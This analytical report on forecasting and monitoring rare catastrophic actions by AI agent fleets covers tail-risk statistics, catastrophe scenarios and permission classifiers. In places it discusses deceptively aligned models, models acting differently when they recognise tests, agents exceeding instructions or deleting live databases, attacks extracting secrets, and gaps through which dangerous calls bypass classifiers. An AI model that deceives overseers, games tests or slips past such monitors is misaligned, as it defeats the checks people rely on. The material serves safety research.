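This is the formula for the fleet's monthly risk, with a prompt above the threshold in place of a catastrophic call. *F*(*τ*) comes from the evaluation set. Angell and colleagues report that the predictions matched the deployment set well at different thresholds.

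The test was much easier than the earlier ones. The deployment set was only 2.3 times larger than the evaluation set, and nearly all of its "unseen" prompts were rewordings of requests in the evaluation set. Angell and colleagues present the forecast as an application of extreme value theory, but they used the observed shares directly and did not fit a model of the tail.

Without a fitted tail, the formula can't predict anything worse than the worst evaluation prompt. None of the 1,000 calls sampled from the fleet had more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, so *F*(1%) is 1 and the formula gives such a call zero probability. The straight line predicts about 20 of them in a month. The result shows that probabilities estimated by importance sampling are accurate enough to use in a forecast, which removes a main weakness of the earlier work.

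### Three sources of error

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) divide the straight-line forecast's error for the riskiest deployment prompt into noise, curvature and the effect of rare kinds of input that the evaluation set lacks.

The noise comes from random sampling, and its distribution is the same for every model apart from its scale. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 event, but on a logarithmic scale its true rarity averages about 1 in 1,780. The method is nearly right about the tenth-highest score, which it treats as a 1-in-100 event when the true average is 1 in 105. The line is therefore too steep on average, which biases its forecasts upward. This bias may explain much of why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high about two thirds of the time.

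When the true tail curves, a straight-line forecast is too high if the scores rise more slowly than the line as prompts become rarer, and too low if they rise faster.

Rare kinds of input can cause the most dangerous error. Suppose 1 call in 10,000 puts one of the fleet's agents in a situation with a 1% chance of catastrophe. That alone would account for the updated fleet's rate of 1 in a million. A sample of 1,000 calls has a 90% chance of including no such call, and however carefully the company fitted the line, it would then describe only the other calls. A month of service would include about 100 such calls. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if common inputs carry little information about rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can do better.

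They also prove that checking whether the evaluation data resemble the deployment data may not help. In their construction, a fraction 2/*N* of deployment prompts comes from a much riskier group, where *N* is the size of the deployment set. As *N* grows, the KL divergence between the evaluation and deployment scores goes to zero, but the gap between their one-in-*N* scores can be arbitrarily large.

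### Eleven models and real users' prompts

To check the forecast on natural data, Schwarzer and Niekum used 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They defined the risk as the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested six Qwen3 models and five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, without additional training.

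Forecasts based on 44 evaluation prompts were too low for all eleven models. At each model's worst deployment size, the highest actual probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. For Gemma 3, the factor was 55 at the smallest size, 5 at 1 billion parameters and 246 at 27 billion.

The experiment did not isolate the cause. Noise alone would tend to push forecasts up, so the likely explanations are a tail that curves upward and rare kinds of prompt that were missing from the sample. A sample of 44 makes both problems more likely. Its ten highest scores are nearly a quarter of the data, so the line fitted to them mostly describes ordinary toxic prompts, and the sample will usually miss any kind of prompt that makes up less than 1% of the total. Reporting each model's worst deployment size also makes the results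 look worse than those of a typical forecast.

Other natural data gave errors in the opposite direction. Schwarzer and Niekum also forecast five scores, including the toxicity and length of replies, from 5,000 prompts to 50,000. On average, the forecasts were too high for four of the five. The researchers suspect that some scores level off near a maximum that the fitted line doesn't account for, although their further checks didn't settle this. For the offensive-word score on the smallest Qwen3 model, the forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 evaluation prompts and too high with 25,000, so a company could not correct for such errors by always adding the same margin.

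### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to change the model instead of the forecast. Their training repeats these steps:

1. Randomly split a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set.
2. Fit the line to the evaluation set's highest scores and extend it.
3. Measure the squared error between the line and the highest scores in the deployment set.
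4. Adjust the model to reduce that error, ignoring any part of the adjustment that would work by raising an input's risk.

The restriction in step 4 matters because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without the restriction, which also used the same split throughout, the forecast improved but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%.

Two experiments tested this with a rare danger that small samples usually miss. In the first, the model Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimized by a search algorithm, so most evaluation sets of 44 prompts contained none, while most deployment sets of 891 contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not seen in training, so the error itself shrank about eightfold. Training the model directly to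 keep the password secret, or correcting the forecast afterward, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

In the second setting, a small neural network moved through a grid toward a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. The researchers' method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14. Ordinary training to earn more reward did about as well, with a factor of 15. When the researchers also corrected each forecast afterward, their method reduced the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training.

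In the password game, much of the improvement came from a larger change than the forecast needed. Training lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude and squeezed the top scores together, which makes any forecast of them more accurate. In a harder version of the game, Schwarzer and Niekum recalculated the improvement with the spread of the scores held nearly constant. The improvement factor fell from 185 to 0.2, so by this measure the forecast got worse. They caution that neither version of the measure is definitive.

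They also developed a gentler form of training that keeps the scores near their original values and mainly straightens the tail. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, where the forecast improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets. Most of that gain remained after the same recalculation. These factors are smaller than 60, but they are better evidence that training can make a tail easier to forecast.

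In an earlier attempt on the toxic prompts, the forecast error fell in all 12 runs even though the training had wrecked the models' ability to reply. When the researchers gave three of the models ordinary prompts, most replies consisted of asterisks. The penalty meant to preserve normal behavior had applied to the wrong token. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for the method.

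As with TAP, the fleet's training data would already have to include the dangerous situations, and a developer who had such data could also use it to train the agents directly to avoid the catastrophe. Schwarzer and Niekum expect their method to be most useful when someone needs many forecasts from small samples, such as when new tasks keep arriving.

### Estimating the tail index

The straight line fixes the tail index at zero. Other researchers estimate the index from the data, hoping it will reveal differences between models that averages miss. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether it does.

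Four open models, with between 3 and 12 billion parameters, each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set. A classifier called Detoxify rated the toxicity of each completion from 0 to 1. Before the full runs, Zhou set five checks that a comparison between two models had to pass:

1. **Equal averages.** The models' mean severity must be nearly the same.
2. **Equal expected shortfall.** So must their average severity over the worst 10% of completions.
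3. **Enough data.** Each model must have at least 500 exceedances.
4. **Good fit.** A statistical test must not reject the GPD for either model.
5. **Stability.** Moving the threshold by two percentage points must change each tail index by less than 0.05.

The first two checks ensure that the tail index adds something new. They require positive evidence that the models are nearly equal, since a small sample can miss a real difference. A pair of models that passes all five checks must also have tail indexes that differ by more than 0.10, with confidence intervals that don't overlap.

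A formula for the sample size follows from the standard error of a tail index, (1 + ξ)/√*k* with *k* exceedances. The error of the difference between two models is √2 times larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, Δ must be at least 2.8 times that error, so

*k* ≥ 2 × 2.8² × (1 + ξ)²/Δ².

When ξ is near zero, this is about 15.7/Δ². If the exceedances are the top 5% of completions, the requirements are:

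| Difference in tail index | Exceedances per model | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |

These figures are minimums because Zhou's final criteria are stricter than the test behind the formula. In simulations with about 1,500 exceedances, the criteria detected a true difference of 0.15 about 90% of the time, but a difference of 0.10 less than half the time.

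If the company compared the 500 exceedances in the fleet's log with another 500 from a second version of the agents, it could reliably detect only a change of about 0.2 or more in the index. A rise from 0.2 to 0.3 would increase the one-in-a-million loss by more than half, but detecting it would take about 2,260 exceedances, or 450,000 priced calls, per version.

### Three false alarms

Zhou's pilot study used 2,000 prompts per condition, which gave 100 exceedances. Adding noise to the internal representation of a model's input appeared to raise the model's tail index from 0.69 to 0.97. The standard error of that difference was about 0.26, so chance alone would typically produce a difference about as large. The generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) passed the test of fit both with and without the noise. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

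The second false alarm came from the toxicity scale. At first all four models appeared to have extremely heavy tails, with indexes from 0.9 to 1.2, although scores capped at 1 can't have a heavy tail. The GPD failed the test of fit for three of the models. Many toxic completions scored just below 1, and for one model, using only the top 1% of completions changed the index from 1.2 to −1.0.

Zhou then converted each score *s* to ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which has no upper limit. At a threshold of the top 1%, the GPD now fitted all four models, and the indexes were between −0.18 and 0. The heavy tails had disappeared. (The original indexes of 0.9 to 1.2 used the top 5%, so part of the change may come from the threshold.)

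The corrected result applies only to the converted scale, because a tail index depends on the scale used to measure severity. If dollar losses have a power-law tail with an index of 0.5, their logarithms have an exponential tail with an index of zero, even though the losses are the same. Light tails in a converted toxicity score therefore don't rule out very large losses from an agent's actions.

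The third false alarm appeared when Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds. One pair, with a difference of 0.139, passed every check except stability, but only at the top 3% threshold. One model's index varied so much between nearby thresholds that the result was probably due to chance. A researcher who had tested only that threshold could have published the difference in good faith.

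No pair met all the criteria. This is weak evidence that tail indexes don't differ, because only one pair was similar enough in its mean and expected shortfall to count. Its tail indexes differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10. The top 1% of 30,000 completions is also only 300 exceedances, fewer than Zhou's minimum of 500. A second measure of severity, based on how improbable each completion was under another model, failed the test of fit for every model. Zhou's checks have so far rejected claims on real data but never confirmed one, so nobody knows how often they would reject a true one.

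### Why the results differ

Jones and colleagues' forecasts were mostly too high, while Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts on toxic prompts were too low. The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference. In the misuse test, one model wrote all the prompts for a substance from the same instructions, so a sample of 1,000 was likely to include most kinds of prompt in the other 90,000. WildChat's prompts came from many people with different aims, and the sample contained only 44 prompts. Angell and colleagues almost entirely avoided this mismatch between sample and larger set because their two sets contained the same requests.

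The straight-line method fixes the tail index at zero, which biases the forecast if the tail is curved. Zhou's fits estimate the index, removing some of that bias but adding noise. The estimates are near zero, consistent with a straight line, but they describe the toxicity of single completions, whereas the line describes the probability that a prompt produces a behavior.

Both approaches need many observations from the tail itself. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the forecast's squared error for a perfectly straight tail. With a deployment set about eight times the size of the evaluation set, fitting the line to the top 200 scores instead of the top 10 reduced this error by a factor of about 12. But 200 of 1,000 calls is too large a share to count as a tail, so the company would have to evaluate far more calls to benefit.

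None of the four studies forecast the behavior of a language model that uses tools. For the fleet, a high forecast would be more useful than a low one. If the line predicts a call with a 6.5% chance of catastrophe, somebody can examine the ten calls behind the prediction to see what the agents were close to doing. A forecast of 1 in a billion could mean that the agents are safe, or that none of the 1,000 calls involved an agent that had found a token for a live database.

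## When does the observed tail say nothing about the worst action?

A low forecast is reassuring only if the losses nobody has seen yet arise in the same way as the ones in the log. The argument against relying on a fitted tail has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Extrapolation assumes that unseen extremes come from the same process as the observed losses.
2. Some catastrophic actions have a different cause.
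3. A good fit to smaller losses may therefore reveal nothing about those actions.

### Two causes in one log

Of the 100,000 calls in the company's log, 500 had potential losses above $70,000, and the fit gave a tail index of 0.2. Extrapolating from that fit gives a chance of about 1 in 6 trillion per call of a loss above $5 million. With an index of 0.3, near the top of the plausible range, the chance is about 1 in 7 billion.

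Suppose that a second, unrelated process causes a loss of just over $5 million in 1 call in a million. Ordinary errors still produce most of the losses up to about $250,000, and the second process produces most of the larger ones. The log has a 90% chance of containing no losses from the second process. If it contains none, the fit, the Q-Q plot and the standard errors would be the same as if that process did not exist. The estimate for $5 million would be nearly 6 million times too low, and its confidence interval would not indicate the error.

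The limit theorem still holds, but it concerns ever higher thresholds. Any threshold high enough to exclude ordinary errors would leave the company with almost no data.

*Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) describes a real example, a statistical study of a storm that hit the coast of Venezuela in December 1999. An airport there recorded 120, 410 and 290 millimeters of rain on three consecutive days, when the previous record since 1961 was 140. Standard extreme-value models could not account for the storm, but a model with three types of heavy rain could. Two types lasted a single day and had a maximum size, while the third consisted of long wet periods and had a heavy tail. The researchers fitted this model to data that included the storm, so it explains the disaster but does not show that anyone could have forecast it.

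### An accident, an attack and a deliberate act

The argument applies better to some kinds of agent action than to others. In July's home-directory deletions, the same mistake on a nearly empty account would have done almost no damage. Small and large losses of this kind share a cause, so the second premise fails. The small losses are then evidence about the large ones, but only if the log covers agents with similar permissions.

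An attacker changes which inputs the agent receives. Suppose one input in a billion would make an agent send out a customer database. Ordinary users would almost never write it, but an attacker who found it could send it a thousand times a day. The Alignment Research Center notes that attackers may search for such inputs with more resources than the developer spent on testing. Mistakes in ordinary use may still reveal the weakness the attacker exploits, but their frequency is a poor guide to how often the attack will happen. Records of past attacks are more relevant, at least until attackers change their methods.

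The observed tail is least informative about deliberate harm. The Alignment Research Center calls a system "deceptively aligned" if it has harmful aims but behaves well during training so that it can cause harm later. Ordinary deletions come from misread paths and wrong guesses, whereas a deliberate one would require a harmful aim and an opportunity. The log could even be misleading, because a more capable model might make fewer careless errors and still be more dangerous. Deliberate harm also has the least evidence behind it. OpenAI, for example, had seen no sign in GPT-5.6 Sol of harmful behavior that was part of a broader misaligned plan.

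A deliberate act could also go unseen because training and testing are much shorter than deployment. The same cause would then operate in all three, so a longer record would eventually include the act.

### Dragon kings

Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, argues that the largest events often have different causes from smaller ones. Many natural and social quantities follow a power law, in which doubling an event's size always divides its probability by about the same factor. On the usual view, a great earthquake starts like a small one but keeps growing, so nothing distinguishes it in advance. Sornette calls extremes "dragon kings" when an extra mechanism has amplified them beyond what the power law predicts.

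One of his examples is Paris, which is several times larger than you would predict from the sizes of other French cities. He attributes this to centuries of centralized government. Another example is a material breaking under stress, where the final rupture releases far more energy than any of the small cracks before it.

Sornette's example from finance is closer to a fleet of agents. The Nasdaq index falls by 10% in a day about once every four years, or 1 trading day in 1,000. If days were independent, three such falls in a row would happen about once in 4 million years, yet crashes of that size have happened many times in recent decades. Sornette concludes that losses become dependent during a crash. Losses from AI agents can also become dependent when the agents share one model.

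Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, object that whether an event looks exceptional depends on the curve it is compared with. They studied 1,543 falls in the Nasdaq between 1971 and 2000. When they fitted one curve to all of them, nearly all of the largest 10% lay outside the confidence limits. When they fitted the same type of curve only to large falls, leaving out the top 1%, even the most extreme falls were consistent with it. They concluded that the first curve described the data poorly. The insured losses from Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the September 11 attacks were also consistent with a power law fitted to the tail.

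Sornette and Ouillon reply that if the largest 10% of falls need their own curve, that is evidence of a second mechanism. This seems too strong, since a single process can easily produce a distribution that no simple curve fits throughout. But Janczura and Weron did find daytime spikes in Australian electricity prices that were too large even for a power law fitted to the tail. The 2013 review *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* calls the evidence for dragon kings inconclusive in several fields, including earthquakes.

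The statistical tests are of limited use to the company. The test in *Power law scaling and "Dragon-Kings" in distributions of intraday financial drawdowns* (2014), for instance, checks whether the largest recorded events follow the same distribution as the rest. A company that has never had a catastrophe has no catastrophe in its records to test. Sornette also believes that warning signs often precede dragon kings, because dragon kings tend to occur when a system is close to a tipping point. Janczura and Weron call this claim controversial and say it needs proof.

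### Estimating the risk from a model's internals

If the log can't reveal a second cause, the model itself might. The Alignment Research Center proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe from a model's internal computations, without finding an input that triggers one. The proposal assumes a detector, such as a weaker but trusted AI system, that judges whether an action is catastrophic. Joining the model to the detector produces one long network that takes in a request and outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The simplest version of the method then works through this network layer by layer:

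1. Describe the incoming requests by a normal distribution with many dimensions.
2. Calculate the averages and correlations that the next layer would produce, and replace its true distribution with a normal distribution that has the same ones.
3. Repeat this for every layer.
4. Read off the probability of a 1 at the end.

The normal distribution covers inputs that nobody has tried, so the estimate can be above zero even when billions of samples contain no catastrophe. But the method has its own version of the shared-cause problem. Suppose the detector flags an action only when 20 measurements are all too high, and each is too high 1% of the time. Treating them as independent gives an estimate of 1 in 10^40, but if one hidden cause raises all 20 together, the true figure is 1 in 100.

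The Alignment Research Center argues that even crude estimates of the probability of catastrophe could expose a deceptive system. Catastrophic actions are complex, it reasons, so a harmless system would almost never take one by accident. A deceptive system would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity, so its probability of catastrophe would be much higher, though still tiny.

Whether this is right depends on what counts as catastrophic. The center gives the example of an engineering assistant that suggests building a doomsday device, and its definition excludes a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. Deleting a company's database takes one request, and agents have done it by accident. After the update, the fleet's accident rate is 1 in a million. A deliberate act with a probability of 1 in a billion would raise the total by only 0.1%, far too little to detect with a crude estimate.

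The center acknowledges serious flaws in the layer-by-layer method. If one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the next layer recomputes it and checks that the two answers match, they always will. But the method estimates a 50% chance of a match because it models the answers as independent coin flips. It can also assign probability to internal states that no input could produce. The detector, too, might never recognize some catastrophes, or might raise false alarms more often than a deceptive system makes mistakes.

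A more elaborate version describes each layer by a set of learned features, chosen by minimizing KL divergence. It has the same problem as divergence scores, because a feature that marks lethal actions is almost useless for describing ordinary inputs, and learning it would barely reduce the divergence. The center considers how to find a better measure one of the main open questions. When it published the proposal, its experiments had not shown an improvement over importance sampling, which also performed best in Wu and Hilton's tests.

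Critics point out that researchers already use similar calculations to prove limits on how much a small change in input can affect a network, and that those limits tend to be very loose. They also expect errors to grow if the detector is a large model that reasons at length. Defenders reply that a best guess can be much tighter than a proven limit, though they too think everything is unlikely to work out as hoped.

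### When a model recognizes a test

Research from 2025 and 2026 indicates that some models can often distinguish a test from real use, and sometimes behave differently when they do. This may be due to a hidden plan, or to training that rewarded extra caution in situations that look like tests.

Either way, a clean test is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Suppose the company tests its agents on 10,000 calls, and the agents recognize 95% of them as tests and never cause a catastrophe when they do. Only the other 500 calls provide evidence about real use, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the catastrophe rate instead of 0.03%. The company probably wouldn't know the 95% figure, either. If the agents recognized every test, clean results would not put any upper bound on the risk in real use, however many there were.

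Making tests more realistic should help, but rare opportunities are hard to stage. An unguarded, unmonitored live database may itself look like a test. The Alignment Research Center describes a harder case, in which a deceptive system misbehaves only after a signal that testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. The center's own method would also miss this unless the estimate included all the information the system had about the inputs it would later receive.

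### Losses with an infinite mean

If the tail index is 1 or more, the mean loss is infinite, and the log may provide little information about the worst losses even when all losses share one cause.

Such distributions are easy to create. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) gives the example of 1/*U*, where *U* is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If a loss is 1/*U* dollars, the chance that it exceeds *x* dollars is 1/*x*, and its 99% VaR is $100. Two independent such losses have a combined 99% VaR of about $205, more than twice the VaR of one. Insurers normally rely on independent risks partly canceling out, but here combining them raises VaR above the sum of the separate VaRs.

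Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, raise concerns about both diversification and infinite means in models of banks' operational losses. Such losses come from failed systems, human error and fraud, so they resemble agents' accidents more than market losses do. The power law that Janczura and Weron fitted to insured catastrophes also has an infinite mean, with an exponent of 0.97 (a tail index of about 1.03).

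A real company's mean loss is finite, but its size may depend on a ceiling that nobody knows. This table shows the average excess above the company's $70,000 threshold, with the scale kept at $8,000 and any excess above the ceiling counted as equal to it:

| Largest possible excess | Tail index 0.2 | Tail index 1.0 | Tail index 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $10,000 | $52,000 | $141,000 |
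| $50 million | $10,000 | $70,000 | $321,000 |
| $5 billion | $10,000 | $107,000 | $1.55 million |

With an index of 0.2, the ceiling makes no noticeable difference. With an index of 1.5, raising the ceiling a thousandfold makes the average 11 times higher, and smaller losses provide almost no evidence about which ceiling is correct.

Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a way to calculate the mean when the ceiling is known. If *H* is the ceiling and the smallest loss is close to zero, their method replaces each loss *Y* with approximately

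*Z* = −*H* × ln(1 − *Y*/*H*).

With a ceiling of $5 million, the transformation turns a loss of $100,000 into $101,000 and a loss of $4.9 million into about $19.6 million. The new values have no upper limit, so analysts can fit a GPD to their tail, reverse the transformation and calculate a finite mean. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies this to pandemic deaths, where the world's population is an obvious ceiling. A company whose agents can reach its customers' systems has no comparable figure to use as a ceiling.

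*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) discusses the same difficulty for US regulators. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions about uncertainty and risk aversion, the expected cost of climate change is infinite, which would imply that society should spend almost everything it has on preventing a catastrophe. Capping the loss at human extinction avoids that conclusion, but the answer then depends heavily on the value of the cap. Phillips-Robins recommends calculating costs and benefits anyway, while also requiring a convincing argument in words for any policy that rests on tiny probabilities of enormous losses. The company could similarly report its mean loss under several caps and explain what kind of event could reach each one.

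### Scenarios priced by underwriters

Another approach is to start with imagined events. US law requires insurers to do this for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive material in Atlanta, a kind of attack that had never happened. The exercise specified the exact street corner, the time of day and the wind.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar process for advanced AI. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimates its probability and cost. The organizers add the result to the expected loss from events that have happened, publish the new total, and start again with another story. Keeping the groups separate lets the underwriters give a dramatic but implausible story a very low probability.

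Suppose underwriters believe there is a 1 in 500 chance each year that the company's agents will delete every customer's data through one shared token, at a cost of $1 billion. This adds $2 million a year to the expected loss. Before the update, the fleet's expected catastrophic losses were $600,000 a year, so the new scenario would account for most of the total. But if the underwriters' probability could be wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the added expected loss could be anywhere from $200,000 to $20 million a year.

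Carpenter and colleagues prove that analysts who ignore imagined scenarios get a lower risk estimate than the authors' own procedure, which includes them. They don't compare either estimate with the true risk, so the proof doesn't show that including the scenarios is more accurate. They allow for mistakes in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume that the mistakes average out to zero. They also assume that each type of catastrophe has a finite mean loss, which excludes the hardest cases.

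They acknowledge that no one can check an estimate for an event that has never happened, and that writers may favor familiar or dramatic scenarios. A misaligned AI system might also read the published scenarios and choose an action nobody had imagined, so they suggest keeping some of them private. Even so, the process could identify a catastrophe with a separate cause before it happened, which fitting a distribution to past losses cannot do.

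### A model of sudden jumps

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models catastrophe as a sudden jump. Some condition, *α*, varies randomly. Below a critical value, *α*_c, the system is stable and causes no loss. Above that value, it jumps to a different state and the loss may be enormous. The central claim is that, for large losses *y*,

P(loss > *y*) = P(*α* ≥ *α*_c + *η*(*y*)),

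where *η*(*y*) shrinks toward zero as *y* grows. If this is correct, a company could limit the risk of extreme losses by keeping the condition well below its critical value, without having to know how large the losses could be.

The claim as stated doesn't follow from the mathematics. If *η*(*y*) shrinks to zero, the chance of exceeding a loss of any size never falls below the chance of crossing the critical value, and this is impossible when losses are finite. Later in the same proof, *η*(*y*) grows with *y* instead. That version makes more sense, because a larger loss then requires going further past the critical value. But the size of the largest losses then depends on how *α* is distributed. In the simplest case, where loss is proportional to the distance past the critical value, a normally distributed *α* gives losses with a light tail, although the paper describes the tail as heavy.

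The model also has no data to support it and doesn't specify what *α* is, though Perrier suggests computing power, the strength of attacks or how independently a system acts. The general idea of a jump fits some agent failures. Once an agent finds an access token for a live database, a single error can delete the database, but the company's log would look much the same as before until that error occurred.

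### Where near misses still help

Near misses in the log can still help a company estimate the risk of a catastrophe, because many catastrophes share at least part of their cause with smaller failures. An accidental deletion like the one at PocketOS requires an agent to act on a guess and to have access to live data. Guesses are common enough to count, even when they do no harm. Suppose agents guess at a target in 1 call in 2,000, and 1 in 500 of those guesses involves live data. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 catastrophe per million calls. The company can make this estimate without fitting a tail or waiting for a disaster. But it can't take the 1-in-500 figure from its overall access records, because agents with live access may get harder tasks and guess more often.

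The company could also sort its near misses by cause before fitting a tail, as the Venezuelan study did with types of rain. Near misses caused by wrong targets might have a light tail and those caused by malicious instructions a heavy one, and a combined fit could hide the difference. But each group would have fewer exceedances, so its tail index would be less certain.

Information about causes may be more useful than a longer list of past losses. Janczura and Weron doubt that dragon kings are generally predictable, but they cite research showing that advance information about limits on generating capacity helps predict when electricity prices will spike. The equivalent for AI agents might be a record of which ones are about to gain access to live systems. A deliberate act might share nothing with ordinary errors except that access and the final delete command. If so, the company could not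 estimate the probability of a deliberate act by counting careless guesses.

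## How should a monitor catch one action in a million?

A company that can't estimate the probability of a catastrophic action may still be able to stop one. The action has to go through a tool call, whatever its cause, and a monitor can examine tool calls before or after they run. The monitor might be a set of rules, another AI model or a person. Its main difficulty is that almost all the calls it examines are harmless.

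### A thousand false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 90% of catastrophic calls (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Over the updated fleet's million calls in a month, it catches 0.9 catastrophes on average and raises about 1,000 false alarms. If only 5,000 of those calls are irreversible, and they include all the catastrophic ones, running the detector only on the irreversible calls catches just as many catastrophes with about five false alarms.

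| Calls checked | False-positive rate | False alarms per month | Catastrophes caught per month | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 8,000 irreversible | 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 5,000 irreversible | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 15% |
| All 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 | 0.9 | 47% |

The second row uses the 0.8% of tool calls that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's sample, so 5,000 in a million is a plausible figure.

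Even the detector in the first row could save far more money than it costs, but only if the reviewer recognizes the real alarm among more than a thousand. If each alarm takes $20 of a reviewer's time, 1,000 alarms cost $20,000, and the detector could prevent $4.5 million in expected losses.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that many people would miss a real alarm. The company paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent, Claude Code, which asked their permission before running commands. One request partway through was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when that request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others. If the fleet's reviewers recognized 5% of real alarms, they would stop a catastrophe about once every two years.

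Professional reviewers might do better than the testers, who were working in a test environment and had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing permission requests with an automated check. But according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic's own reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives.

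An average accuracy score says little about any of this. A detector that never raises an alarm is right about 99.9999% of the fleet's calls, while the 90% detector is right about only 99.9%. Averaging the accuracy on harmful and harmless calls separately is better, but it can still favor the wrong detector:

- **Detector A** catches 99% of catastrophic calls and flags 5% of harmless ones, for an average accuracy of 97%.
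- **Detector B** catches 70% and flags 0.01%, for an average of 85%.

If the company can review 100 alarms a month, it can review all of B's and catch 70% of catastrophes. It can review only 1 in 500 of A's 50,000 alarms, which would catch about 0.2%. A might be the better detector at a stricter setting, but its average score doesn't show whether it is. The company should work out how many alarms it can review properly and compare the detectors' recall at that number of alarms.

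The monitor's recall is hard to measure because the company needs examples of dangerous calls to estimate it, and those are rare. The company can estimate the false-positive rate from ordinary traffic, which is plentiful.

### Severity and reversibility

The monitor's first job is to score how much damage each call could do and whether anybody could undo it. Claude Code has a simple version of this in auto mode, which replaces most permission requests with an automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

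1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run without a check.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run without one, because users can review them through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and changes outside the folder, goes to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each call.

Rules like these take almost no compute to run, but any dangerous call in the first two tiers goes unchecked. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which Claude Code took 142 dangerous actions during deliberately ambiguous maintenance tasks. The reported figures imply that 51 of them never reached the classifier.

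Checking only irreversible calls may also prevent fewer false alarms than the table suggests. Irreversible calls look more dangerous than file reads, so a detector will probably flag them more often. If all 1,000 of the fleet's false alarms came from the 5,000 irreversible calls, ignoring the other calls would save computation but wouldn't prevent any false alarms. In the stress test, the false-positive rate was 19.8% across all actions but 31.9% among those that reached the classifier.

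A score also has to reflect what the command would do in its setting. Anthropic instructs its classifier to look through wrappers and judge what they run, such as the contents of a script the agent wrote. Even so, the same deletion can be harmless in one folder and ruinous in another. The setting can also make a command reversible. If the fleet's owner added a 48-hour delay like Railway's to 4,000 of its 5,000 irreversible calls, only 1,000 would still need a check.

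### Checks before the action runs

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an alarm afterward could not have prevented it. High-stakes calls need a check before they run.

Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking. If it flags a call, the second reasons about the call at more length and makes the final decision. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless calls but missed 17% of dangerous ones.

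The second stage is worth using if the false blocks it avoids would cost more than the extra misses it allows. If these rates held for the fleet, those misses would add about $520,000 a month to expected losses. Across all million calls, the second stage would avoid 81,000 false blocks, so it would pay for itself if each one cost more than about $6.40. Across the 5,000 irreversible calls, it would avoid only about 400, so each would have to cost nearly $1,300. The company might sensibly use both stages for most calls and only the stricter first stage for the irreversible ones.

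The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. This prevents the agent's explanations from misleading the classifier, and hides any malicious instructions in a web page from it. The drawback is that the classifier sometimes can't determine where the agent got the name of the thing it is trying to delete.

Estimates of how much the classifier misses vary widely:

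| Dangerous actions tested | Number | Share missed | Fleet's expected catastrophic loss per month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | $285,000 |
| Clearly dangerous commands, from the study of testers | 1,053 | 11% | $550,000 |
| Real cases where the agent exceeded its instructions | 52 | 17% | $850,000 |
| Ambiguous maintenance tasks, from the stress test | 142 | 81% | $4 million |

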